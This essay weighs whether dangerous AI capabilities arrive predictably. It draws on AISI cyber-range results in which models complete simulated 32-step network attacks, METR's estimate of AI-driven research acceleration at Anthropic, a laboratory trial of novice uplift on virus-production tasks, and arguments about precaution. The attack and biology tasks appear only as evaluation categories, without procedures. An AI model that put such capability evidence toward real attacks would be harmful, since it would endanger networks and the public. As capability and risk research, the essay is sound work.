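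AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, uses the same kind of measure as METR. AISI has estimates of how long an expert would take on each of a set of self-contained security tasks, and it checked these estimates by timing people on over a third of the tasks. It then calculates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes 80 per cent of the time. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to compare models fairly over time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

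In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. To check whether one unusual model was responsible for that figure, AISI left out each model in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" both trends. AISI does not know whether these two results are an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

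Mythos Preview appeared a little over six months after Sonnet 4.5. By a rough calculation, six months of growth from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes gives about 27 minutes at the November rate and about 39 minutes at the February rate. Yet Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six of AISI's tasks that take an expert more than eight hours. Sonnet 4.5 may have been somewhat below the trend line when it came out, and six tasks are very few, but that result is hard to reconcile with either rate.

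The leave-one-out check was a sensible robustness test, and it showed that the February trend fairly described the models up to that point. But it could not establish whether the next model would follow the trend. The same is true of any test that uses only existing models, including most of those in the forecasting literature.

AISI's task collection now has the same problem that METR's had. Its longest task takes 12 hours, and without the token limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. Even with the limit, the upper error bars are very wide. The limit also makes the published horizons understate what a well-funded user could get out of the same model.

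### One simulated attack, two scores

AISI also runs longer exercises called cyber ranges. One simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, in which the model starts with a foothold and faces no defenders. AISI can score the exercise by whether the model finishes, which is an all-or-nothing metric, or by how many steps it completes, which gives partial credit. The exercise therefore repeats Schaeffer and colleagues' comparison of metrics for a frontier system and a capability that matters.

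Before April 2026 the first score, completed attacks, was zero for every model. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that Mythos Preview then became the first to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. The second score, the average number of steps completed, had already been rising. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model before Mythos Preview, averaged 16 steps, about halfway through the attack. Someone who looked only at completed attacks would have missed this progress and seen the capability appear suddenly.

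This supports the metric explanation, and a regulator should want the second score. But Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February and announced Mythos Preview in April, so an observer who treated 16 steps as the alarm had only about two months' warning. Completing half the steps also did not mean that half the time needed to reach all of them had passed.

A model's average step count cannot by itself show whether the model will finish the exercise next month or lacks a skill it needs. If the steps must be taken in order and are all equally hard, a model that averages 16 of 32 steps has about a 95 per cent chance of getting through each one, and it should finish the whole exercise in about one attempt in five. Yet nobody had recorded a finish. Bad luck could explain that if there were only a few attempts. More likely, some of the later steps were much harder than the early ones, and a model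 that cannot get past one of those steps can still average 16 with no chance of finishing.

Success rates then rose quickly. AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the first range in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second range, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished the first range in 3 of 10. If we make the simplifying assumption that all steps are equally difficult, raising the success rate for a whole range from 30 to 60 per cent requires raising the rate per step only from about 96.3 to 98.4 per cent. AISI concludes that a notable jump can come from a later version of the same model, without a new release.

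AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens per attempt and found that performance would probably keep improving with a larger budget, especially for recent models. Whether a model can complete the attack in a test therefore depends partly on how much the tester is willing to pay, and an attacker may be willing to pay more.

The simulated network had no active defenders, so finishing the exercise does not show that a model has crossed the threshold for severe harm. AISI says its evidence does not establish "when AI will reach any particular capability threshold", or how well these skills would work against defended systems. AISI did see the growth and had told the government it was fast, but the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, still said that cyber capabilities were advancing "much faster than we expected".

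### Did the trend break in 2026?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies' claims, concluded from the Epoch index that the same models were near trend. He and AISI can both be right, because in a simple average of 40 skills, a 40-point gain in one skill raises the average by only one point, which would be hard to notice beside a normal annual rise of 14 or 15. Marcus's reading is a good answer to the claim that AI in general has leapt ahead, but it doesn't help a network administrator who needs to know about cyber ability in particular.

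Newer evidence on the general pace is less reassuring. METR sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks to find out how much AI systems were speeding up the company's own research. They used an internal Anthropic index that combines many tests, most with checkable answers. They estimated that from October 2025 the index rose about 1.9 times as fast as before. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, reports that the index's growth increased from about 15 points a year to about 29, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the speed-up. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

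At the low end of that last range, 1.1, there is hardly any acceleration and the steady trend is intact. At 2.9, the trend broke about a year before anyone outside could see it. METR also estimated that by October 2026 AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the extra speed, but called this figure a guess.

Outsiders cannot do much to narrow the range. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers move faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks the report "is missing too much". The complaint is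 fair, but it does not help the sceptic on step 4, because the public has less chance of seeing a dangerous capability coming if the best evidence about the pace of progress is kept secret.

The shape of the acceleration is also debatable. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) says that the public models alone could support a case for a single jump at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. He was always sceptical of that reading, and he thinks the internal models in METR's chart rule it out. A LessWrong user (dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*) re-plotted the chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also matched the data quite well. This is an informal comment about a handful of points, but the difference matters for forecasting because a steeper slope can be projected into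 next year, while the timing of another jump is unknown.

Naam gives other reasons to doubt the acceleration. He points out that much of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of it. METR had concluded that changes in the growth of training computation could not explain it, but Anthropic redacted the supporting evidence.

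### Benchmarks against real work

Naam's more damaging criticism is that the charts measure the wrong thing. In 2026 OpenAI and Google published data on how AI performs on tasks that their own staff give it. Naam reports that, at an 80 per cent success rate, the tasks were about 9 minutes long at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on the benchmarks were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

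METR had expected some gap. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria for success, and its human testers lack an employee's background knowledge. METR tells readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire two hours. Naam says that people had estimated the gap at up to tenfold, much smaller than the one he finds.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at one doubling every four months it would delay a forecast by about 20 months. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-task horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trends implied. If so, the gap is widening, and correcting every forecast by the same 20 months would not work. His figures come from two companies and a short period, and he had to adjust one of them, so the growth rate in particular needs more data.

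If Naam is right, dangerous capabilities may arrive later than the charts suggest, at least those that resemble messy office work. Anyone who favours lighter regulation can reasonably take comfort from that. But it supports step 5 by a different route, and it undermines step 4, because a benchmark that overstates practical skill by an unknown and changing factor is a poor tool for predicting when a capability will cross a threshold.

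The size of the error also varies by domain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of about two hours on METR's software tasks, while METR puts the model's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. On AISI's security tasks, its horizon was 16 minutes at the stricter 80 per cent level. A regulator could not have inferred the model's horizon on a fourth kind of task from any single trend line.

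### What forecasters expected

Besides trend lines, forecasters can weigh news from the companies and their own experience with the models, which may make their predictions more accurate than extrapolation alone. Their record so far is mixed, and most of the recorded misses are in the same direction.

Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at UC Berkeley, has run forecasting contests with real money. According to CSET's account of the first two, forecasts made in 2021 badly underestimated how language models would score on certain tests a year later, while those made in 2022 for 2023 were much more accurate. The improvement is some evidence for step 3, since forecasters can learn, but these forecasts covered named benchmarks one year ahead.

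Forecasters have continued to guess too low since then. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gave a 24-hour median that seemed much too conservative to the forecaster within about a month.

The METR assessment surprised even people who expected fast progress. The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research automates itself within a few years. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calls the AI-driven speed-up at Anthropic "very unexpected" and puts it five months ahead of the group's own scenario if METR's estimates are right. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (thezvi) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had given about a 4 per cent chance to an acceleration like the one METR found. Eli Lifland moved his median date for a "superhuman AI researcher" from about 2030 to 2027. The group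 defines this as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher also known for taking fast progress seriously, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Mowshowitz thinks the forecasters had no excuse. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their own acceleration in public for months, and six weeks before METR's report Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. He thinks many people were correcting an earlier failure to update. His argument is the best defence of step 4 against the forecasters' record, because it separates what people could have foreseen from what they did foresee. But a company's statements about its own progress are hard to weigh, since it may have commercial reasons to exaggerate and the public could not check them. Regulators will usually face the same difficulty.

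The record of surprises also does not mean that the most alarming forecast is now the best one. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, as seeing "a reasonable chance" of a mass-casualty disaster or an overthrown government within six months. Most people in his field expect such risks to be a few years away. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50 per cent.

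*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation review, explains why it is hard to choose between these forecasters. Few of the field's forecasts have come due, so nobody can say whose probabilities are well calibrated. Leading benchmarks often stop being informative within two years of release, because models reach the top of the scale or have seen the questions in training. People with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. The review also compares two surveys of AI researchers, between which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047.

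### A threshold that moved

Forecasting a date from even a perfect trend requires a threshold, and the AI Futures Project has been unusually open about how it chooses one. Its threshold is the "automated coder", which it defines much like the superhuman researcher. A company that had one would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The date of this stage matters a good deal because, in the project's account, progress then speeds up and control over AI becomes harder, even though an automated coder is not itself a weapon.

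In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. They had switched to METR's new tasks and added new models, and Kokotajlo now believed that the horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. Anyone could have examined these reasons using METR's published data. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80 per cent horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Readers could not check that impression against the data in the same way.

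Going from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings. At four months each, that brings the date forward by a little over six months, or roughly a third of the total change. This is only an approximation, because the project's actual model allows the trend to bend upwards. METR's chart was public throughout, but Kokotajlo could not have worked out from it which figure was right. He may well have been right to change his figure, but he did so because of his experience using a model that already existed. Such experience can help people recognise a threshold as it approaches, but it is a poor basis for forecasting one.

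By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had gone further in the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, calling it a "huge" weakness of their method that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They also acknowledged that people disagree strongly about whether the trend should bend upwards, which can lead to vastly different predictions.

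Their preferred replacement is to track how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They subtract one from the speed-up and estimate how long the remainder takes to double. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the remainder is 0.5. After one doubling they work twice as fast, and after another, three times. This is a better proxy in one respect, because it measures the effect people care about rather than performance on a test. But somebody still has to decide what speed-up is equivalent to not needing the engineers.

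The threshold for an automated coder should be one of the easier ones to define, because the forecasters write software, data are plentiful, and the companies involved are trying to reach it. The skill level a model would need to help someone make a biological weapon is much less clear, and forecasters have no comparable experience to check their estimates against.

### What the cyber case allowed a government to know

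A government that followed this evidence closely would have had a good idea of the danger and of where the trend was heading. White papers had described AI-assisted cyberattacks for years, and the government's own testers were reporting faster growth with each estimate. Ng's confidence in gradual progress was justified to that extent, and this was a capability people already knew to look for.

It would have been much less sure about the pace, because the official estimate of the doubling time nearly halved between November and February, and the new estimate also stopped holding within about two months. It would have been wrong about the date, because no trend line available at the end of 2025 predicted a completed 32-step attack in April 2026. The partial score showed that models were getting closer to completing the attack, but it could not be used to predict which step would hold them up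 or for how long.

In May, AISI responded without waiting for a better estimate. It told organisations to invest in basic security now, pointed them to official advice on using AI models to find weaknesses in their own systems, and began building harder ranges with active defences.

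## How capability turns into harm: trials and risk models

AISI's count of completed steps gave early warning in its simulated attack, but people who fear a real attack care mostly about whether it succeeds. Similarly, a self-driving car that nearly avoids a pedestrian still hits them. If severe harm generally works this way, the all-or-nothing metric is the one that matters, and the metric explanation is less reassuring than it sounds, even if the scoring caused every reported jump.

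Anderljung and colleagues' definition of a dangerous capability already sets a threshold, because a capability counts only if it is "sufficient" for severe harm. Wei prefers strict metrics for the more practical reason that researchers improve what they measure and so should measure the result people want. An online commenter on the Stanford paper applied the idea of a threshold to biology, writing that an AI that can design 90 per cent of a pathogen might do no harm, while one that can design all of it could be lethal.

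Schaeffer and colleagues don't need to deny any of this, because in their account the sharp score can be calculated from the smooth one. The commenter was hopeful too, concluding that researchers should look for smooth measures that track the dangerous outcome. A threshold in harm can therefore still come with good warning, if somebody can do the calculation for that harm. For a biological attack, that means knowing how much a model helps at each step and whether the gains multiply.

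### A laboratory trial with two kinds of score

Early studies of this question mostly tested planning on paper. In 2024 the RAND Corporation asked people to plan a biological attack, some of them with a language model, and found no significant difference in the quality of the plans. The models were public ones that sometimes refused to help, and they are long obsolete. Hands-on studies were rare, and most were very small or short.

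*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off. Participants got safety training and a short course on using language models, but no protocols and no help from staff. The judges did not know which group each sample came from.

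The five tasks together resembled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, grow cells, assemble DNA, produce a virus that does not cause disease, and measure a quantity of RNA. Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered success at all three middle tasks as an all-or-nothing endpoint. Four people with language models (5.2 per cent) and five with only the internet (6.6 per cent) achieved it. Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

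They also gave partial credit by dividing the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps and counting how many people in each group got through each one. The group with language models did better on 21 of the 22. Using a statistical model, they estimated an 81 to 96 per cent probability, depending on the task, that language models helped people get further. People with language models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

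The all-or-nothing score shows no benefit and the partial-credit score shows a modest one, for the same participants doing the same work. As in AISI's simulated attack, the partial score may be an early sign of full success, but a would-be attacker who completes most of the work has still made nothing. Testing whether the partial score predicts the all-or-nothing one would require a repeat of the trial with better models, and nobody appears to have published one. Hong and colleagues chose the 22-step analysis to explore the data, so it is weaker evidence than an endpoint fixed in advance.

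The trial had little power to detect small effects. Its designers had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the other group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. It is more informative about large effects. Vaccaro and colleagues define uplift as performance with AI divided by performance without it, and suggest a fivefold gain as an example of the smallest uplift that would raise safety concerns. The 95 per cent interval for the main endpoint runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so a gain of that size is unlikely for novices using the models of mid-2025 under these conditions.

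### Why the laboratory result surprised people

The gains were much larger on computer-based work. Zhang (2026) reports in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and that they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with an expert score. Writing for METR (2026), a co-author of the laboratory trial reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet participants in both arms of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Watching someone handle cells may teach a beginner more than reading about it, and beginners often cannot tell when a model's advice is wrong. In that trial, the models often gave wrong answers on the DNA task, the only one of the five on which their users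 did worse.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's result before they knew it: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was 12 per cent success without language models and 27 per cent with them. The virologists were the least accurate, at 30 and 40 per cent, and the superforecasters the most accurate, at 8 and 16. These forecasts were too high, whereas forecasts of benchmark scores and time horizons have mostly been too low. A regulator who responded to the low forecasts by assuming that everything arrives sooner than expected would have overestimated this trial's result even more.

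It is unclear how reassuring the result is in late 2026. METR notes that four frontier models came out while the trial was running, and much stronger ones have followed. Participants may also have got less out of the models than they could have. Two in five never uploaded a photograph of their work for a model to examine, although those who used the models more did not do noticeably better. Hong and colleagues say their findings may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. On the other hand, if novices fail because they lack manual skills that are hard to learn from text, a better chatbot may not solve the problem. After learning the result, the forecasters expected 7 per cent of novices with language models to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11 per cent in 2030, much slower growth than the benchmark trends.

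### Do small gains multiply?

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks and estimated the benefit on a typical task. Language models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

A gain of 1.4 at each step could compound into a much larger one. If a project needs five independent steps and a model multiplies the chance of success at each by 1.4, it multiplies the chance of completing the project by 1.4⁵, or about 5.4. That would pass the fivefold mark of Vaccaro and colleagues, although the gain at each step is far below it. This is frightening for someone who thinks harm has a threshold, because tests of separate skills would all give mild results.

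The trial does not establish the 5.4, first because the 1.4 is uncertain. Its interval includes 1, which would mean no benefit, and raising its two ends to the fifth power gives a range from 0.22, a large hindrance, to more than 120.

The gain also cannot be the same for every task. About 78 per cent of the internet group passed the liquid-measuring task, so a 1.4-fold gain would put the pass rate above 100 per cent. Help can add little to a step that most people can already do. The observed ratios for the five tasks were 1.05, 1.25, 0.85, 1.54 and 1.58, which multiply to 2.7.

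Independence is the weakest assumption, as it was for language models' tokens. If the same people succeed at every step, a 1.4-fold gain at each step is only a 1.4-fold gain overall, because it adds people who can do everything. The trial looks closer to this extreme. A rough calculation from the success rates on each task predicts that two or three people would have completed all three core tasks if success at each were independent, but nine did. Some of that clustering arises because participants had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce the virus, but allowing for this rule raises the expected number only to about four. The rest presumably reflects differences between people in skill and persistence.

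Using a statistical model that accounts for such differences, Hong and colleagues estimate the combined gain on the three core tasks at 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Three independent gains of 1.4 would have given 2.7. The best estimate is therefore that the gains hardly multiplied, though there are too few data to rule out that they did.

The trial also left out parts of a real project. Staff supplied the materials and equipment, and participants did the tasks separately without having to combine them. A real attacker would face more steps, and nobody has measured how much a model would help with those. More steps make complete success rarer, but the model's gains would also multiply across more steps if they are roughly independent.

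A ratio can also mislead when the starting point is close to zero. If nobody can do something unaided, Vaccaro and colleagues' ratio becomes infinite as soon as one person succeeds with AI. They treat this as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the highest scrutiny, and it is the purest case of threshold harm. The laboratory trial did not meet this condition, because five people finished the core tasks using only the internet.

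### Many people, each with a threshold

Even if every attacker faces a sharp threshold, total harm can rise gradually. Suppose a crime requires 100 points of skill, and the 1,000 people who would like to commit it have between 0 and 100 points, spread evenly. A model that adds 10 points to everyone makes about 100 of them capable, and one that adds 20 points makes about 200 capable. Because the number of capable people rises in a straight line, police who saw the first hundred cases would have a fair idea of how many more to expect as models improved.

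This is probably the best argument against the threshold reply, and people do differ a good deal in skill. Even among the trial's novices, some finished everything without help while others failed at the first task. But the argument depends on how skill is distributed. If 900 of the 1,000 people have between 40 and 50 points, a model that adds 40 points makes almost none of them capable, while one that adds 60 makes them all capable.

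Parry and colleagues' survey gives a rough idea of what informed people expect. They asked forecasters to suppose various results of a future trial and, for each, to estimate the probability that in 2028 a human-caused outbreak, accidental or deliberate, would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median forecast was 0.3 per cent if 5 per cent of novices with language models completed the core tasks, 0.7 per cent if 25 per cent did, and 1.3 per cent if 50 per cent did.

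On this view, if novice success rose tenfold, the risk would rise a little over fourfold, with no sudden jump. It makes sense that risk would rise more slowly than novice success, because an outbreak also requires an accident or someone who wants to cause one, and accidents in existing laboratories have little to do with what novices can do. These are judgements, though, and the forecasters disagreed widely. In the first survey, the middle half of their estimates of outbreak risk ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. They came closer to agreement after they learned the trial's result and saw one another's forecasts.

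Other harms on Anderljung and colleagues' list more clearly grow gradually with capability. A model that writes better scam emails deceives a few more people, and one that writes more persuasive propaganda changes a few more minds. Partial credit corresponds to partial harm in these cases, so a smooth score is a reasonable guide to what will happen. Even then, an institution can turn gradual change into a sudden outcome. Propaganda that moves half a per cent of voters can decide a close election, though it would make no difference in a landslide.

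### One chain against many small harms

In this invented model, s is the chance that a person gets one step right, and AI help raises it. The model compares 100,000 attempts at a one-step fraud with 100 groups that each attempt a catastrophic attack once. The attack takes ten independent steps, all of which must succeed. The third column assumes that all the groups are equally skilled. In the last column their skills differ, with the chance per step spread evenly from 0.2 below the average to 0.2 above it.

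| Average chance per step | Successful frauds in 100,000 attempts | Successful attacks in 100 attempts, equal skill | Successful attacks in 100 attempts, mixed skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50,000 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 60,000 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 70,000 | 2.8 | 7.1 |
| 0.8 | 80,000 | 10.7 | 22.6 |

As s rises from 0.5 to 0.8, fraud rises by 60 per cent, while successful attacks rise about 110-fold if the groups are alike and about 50-fold if they differ. The critics of the threshold reply are right that mixing people of different skill softens the curve. Mixing also brings the danger forward, because the mixed groups succeed more often at every level in the table. Although a catastrophe either happens or doesn't, its risk climbs steeply but continuously. None of the columns contains a jump, so "threshold" is a loose word for how the risk changes.

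The more important difference is that people can learn much more about s from the frauds than from the attack. If the police know how many frauds people attempt, they can calculate s almost exactly from last year's total, because when s is 0.7, chance would rarely move the total by more than a few hundred. A single group attempting the attack fails 97 times in 100 when s is 0.7 and still fails 89 times in 100 when s is 0.8, so several years without a disaster would be poor evidence that s had stayed low, especially if attempts were rare. Someone who wanted to follow the rise would have to measure the steps, as Hong and colleagues did and as AISI does for cyberattacks. Partial-credit metrics are thus most valuable for the harms where partial success hurts nobody, provided that the steps people test resemble the real ones, which is hard to check.

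In the mixed-skill column, when the average is 0.7, the more skilled half of the groups accounts for about 94 per cent of the successes. A trial of novices mostly measures the less skilled half. METR also points out that the laboratory trial directly tested only one route to harm, and that studies of whether AI helps teams of experts design something new will be much harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define when nobody has done the task before. If novices had gained a lot, there would be reason to worry about both groups, but the fact that they did not gain much doesn't tell us whether experts would.

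### Diffusion and defences

The invented model assumes that a new capability leads to attempts immediately and that attackers meet no resistance. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that in reality capabilities take longer to be put to use and defences are stronger. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the slides for a talk on their joint work, Narayanan distinguishes invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work, building the next language model is invention, turning it into a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool widely is diffusion. Narayanan stresses the gap between models and products, and says that tests of a model do not show whether products built on it are useful.

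For harms that need wide adoption, this is a good reason to expect delay. Large job losses would require thousands of companies to reorganise their work, and those changes would be visible as they happened. It is a much weaker reason to expect delay in the ten-step attack, which a single group could carry out after adopting a model early, without having to persuade any customers.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that their argument about slow diffusion concerns jobs. They argue separately that society can make itself resilient to misuse. They say that keeping a capability out of the wrong hands relies on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads the defences widely. Against biological misuse, those defences might include checks on orders for genetic material, disease surveillance and stocks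 of protective equipment.

Defences work very well against a chain because an attacker has to get past every one of them. In the invented model, if s is 0.8 and a new check stops 90 per cent of attacks, the 10.7 successes per hundred attempts with equal skill fall to about 1.1. A second check that is just as good and fails independently would cut them to 0.1. A defence can therefore keep harm low while capability grows, whether or not the growth is smooth.

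This protection is temporary. One such check cancels the effect of a rise in s from about 0.64 to 0.8, but a model that brings another rise of similar effect would push the risk back up. Defenders stay ahead only if they build fast enough, and Narayanan and Kapoor make their case conditional on that. They write that policymakers must either "invest heavily in improving resilience" or later be forced into more onerous and less effective measures. Their optimism about misuse is therefore a claim about what governments could do, and like the case for regulation, it depends on having time to prepare.

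*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply, argues that gradual impact doesn't show that AI resembles earlier technologies, though it says their policy conclusions may be right for other reasons. It accepts that impacts may well arrive gradually "at first". The table shows the same pattern. With groups of equal skill, raising s from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half a successful attack per hundred attempts, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 adds about eight. Someone who had seen only the first rise would have had good reason to call the change slow.

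## Whether precaution depends on surprise

According to step 5 of the inference, if dangers cannot arrive unannounced, a government can wait until they come into view. This would follow if surprise were the only reason for precaution. But precaution is older than language models, and its defenders have justified it in several ways. Some of their reasons weaken a good deal when a danger becomes foreseeable, and others hardly change.

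### Weak and strong precaution

Most of the debate about precaution comes from environmental law. In Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), governments agreed that where the environment faces serious or permanent damage, scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing "cost-effective measures" to prevent it. This is the standard example of the weak form of the precautionary principle, under which a government may still reject a measure because it costs too much or wouldn't work.

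Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, describes the strong form as the view that uncertainty is itself a reason to take precautions, so if we cannot rule out serious harm, we must take serious measures to prevent it. Some versions also reverse the burden of proof, so that whoever creates a risk has to show that it is acceptable. According to a Cato Institute article, the strong form also isn't limited to serious or irreversible damage.

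The best-known critic of the strong form is the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) argues that it leads "in no direction at all", because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. Suppose a government is considering a ban on a model that might help one person make a dangerous virus and another develop a vaccine. The strong form forbids releasing the model because of the virus, but it also forbids the ban because that could prevent the vaccine.

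Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that the principle is useful as a rule about who must prove safety, since it requires companies to research the risks of what they make. If capabilities were predictable, AI developers would still bear this burden of proof but could meet it more easily. A developer could submit a forecast that its next model will stay well below a dangerous level of capability, and a regulator could check the forecasting method against earlier models.

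The weak form changes even less. Principle 15 mentions uncertainty only to bar governments from using it as an excuse for delay, and a perfect forecast would remove that excuse anyway. International lawyers usually call action against a known danger "prevention" and reserve "precaution" for uncertain ones. A danger that everyone can foresee therefore moves from precaution to prevention, but the reason to act on it is no weaker. Better forecasts do matter when judging whether a measure is "cost-effective", because they may show that a cheaper or later one would be enough.

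### Acting when the odds are known

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower version called the Core Precautionary Principle. It uses maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin would be absurd as a rule for every decision, since nobody who followed it would ever cross a road. Gardiner therefore restricted it to cases in which decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and would risk an unacceptable outcome by choosing any other option. He also required that the bad outcomes be realistic.

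Predictability matters for the first of these conditions. If forecasters could attach sound probabilities to dangerous capabilities, Gardiner's principle would no longer apply and ordinary cost-benefit analysis would replace it. But forecasts of benchmark scores don't provide those probabilities. The forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed had plenty of information about AI capabilities, and the middle half of their first estimates of outbreak risk still covered a 200-fold range.

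Critics of Gardiner's principle would do better to attack the condition about gains. People care about what AI might add to medicine and science, so it is hard to argue that they have little to lose by choosing the cautious option. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) objects to the whole project. It points to a handful of precautionary practices in navigation that nobody can rank from weak to strong, and that together match our intuitions better than Gardiner's formula does.

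Buchak's alternative applies even when the probabilities are known exactly. Ordinary decision theory weights each outcome by its probability. She argues that a rational person may give worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would give them, because two people who agree on all the odds can reasonably differ about how much to risk.

Suppose that without a rule there is a 2 per cent chance of a disaster that costs 100, and that a rule costing 3 would remove the chance entirely. The expected loss without the rule is 2, so on ordinary reasoning the rule is not worth having. In one of Buchak's examples, a cautious person squares the probability of the better outcome. Here 0.98 squared is about 0.96, which leaves a weight of about 0.04 for the disaster. The loss without the rule then counts as almost 4, so the rule is worth having. The cautious person would still reject a rule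 that cost 5, because this method, unlike the strong principle, counts the cost of precautions.

Everyone in the example knows that the chance of disaster is 2 per cent, and the case for the rule comes from how bad the disaster would be, not from surprise. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes two possible bases for precaution. Ambiguity-aversion is a dislike of acting when the probabilities are unclear, while risk-avoidance applies "even when we can assign sharp probabilities". The paper argues that risk-avoidance is the better foundation. If that is right, even excellent forecasts from the metric explanation would remove only the weaker support for precaution.

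Buchak argues that when we choose for other people in public policy, we should presume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be, because we often don't know how much risk they would accept. Her argument concerns climate policy and future generations. Applying it to AI requires further argument, since many people who would bear the risk are alive and can vote. She also notes that attitudes to risk matter most in one-off gambles with very unequal outcomes, because the results of repeated gambles average out. That fits the contrast between fraud, which happens thousands of times a year, and a catastrophic attack that needs to succeed only once.

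### Which choice can be undone

Economists have another argument for acting before the evidence is complete. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a developer deciding whether to build on wild land. Building is irreversible, but waiting keeps the choice open, and people may later know more about what the land is worth. Arrow and Fisher showed that this flexibility has a value that a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out. Their argument does not assume that anyone is risk-averse.

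Publishing an AI model for anyone to download is a similar choice, because the developer cannot recall it. Suppose a published model would bring benefits of 20, including 5 in the first year, and has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm of 100. Publishing now has an expected value of 20 − 10 = 10. But suppose a year of testing would show for certain whether the model is dangerous. A developer who waits loses the first year's 5 and publishes only if the model is safe, so the expected value is 0.9 × 15 = 13.5. Waiting is better, even though publishing now would also be worthwhile on average.

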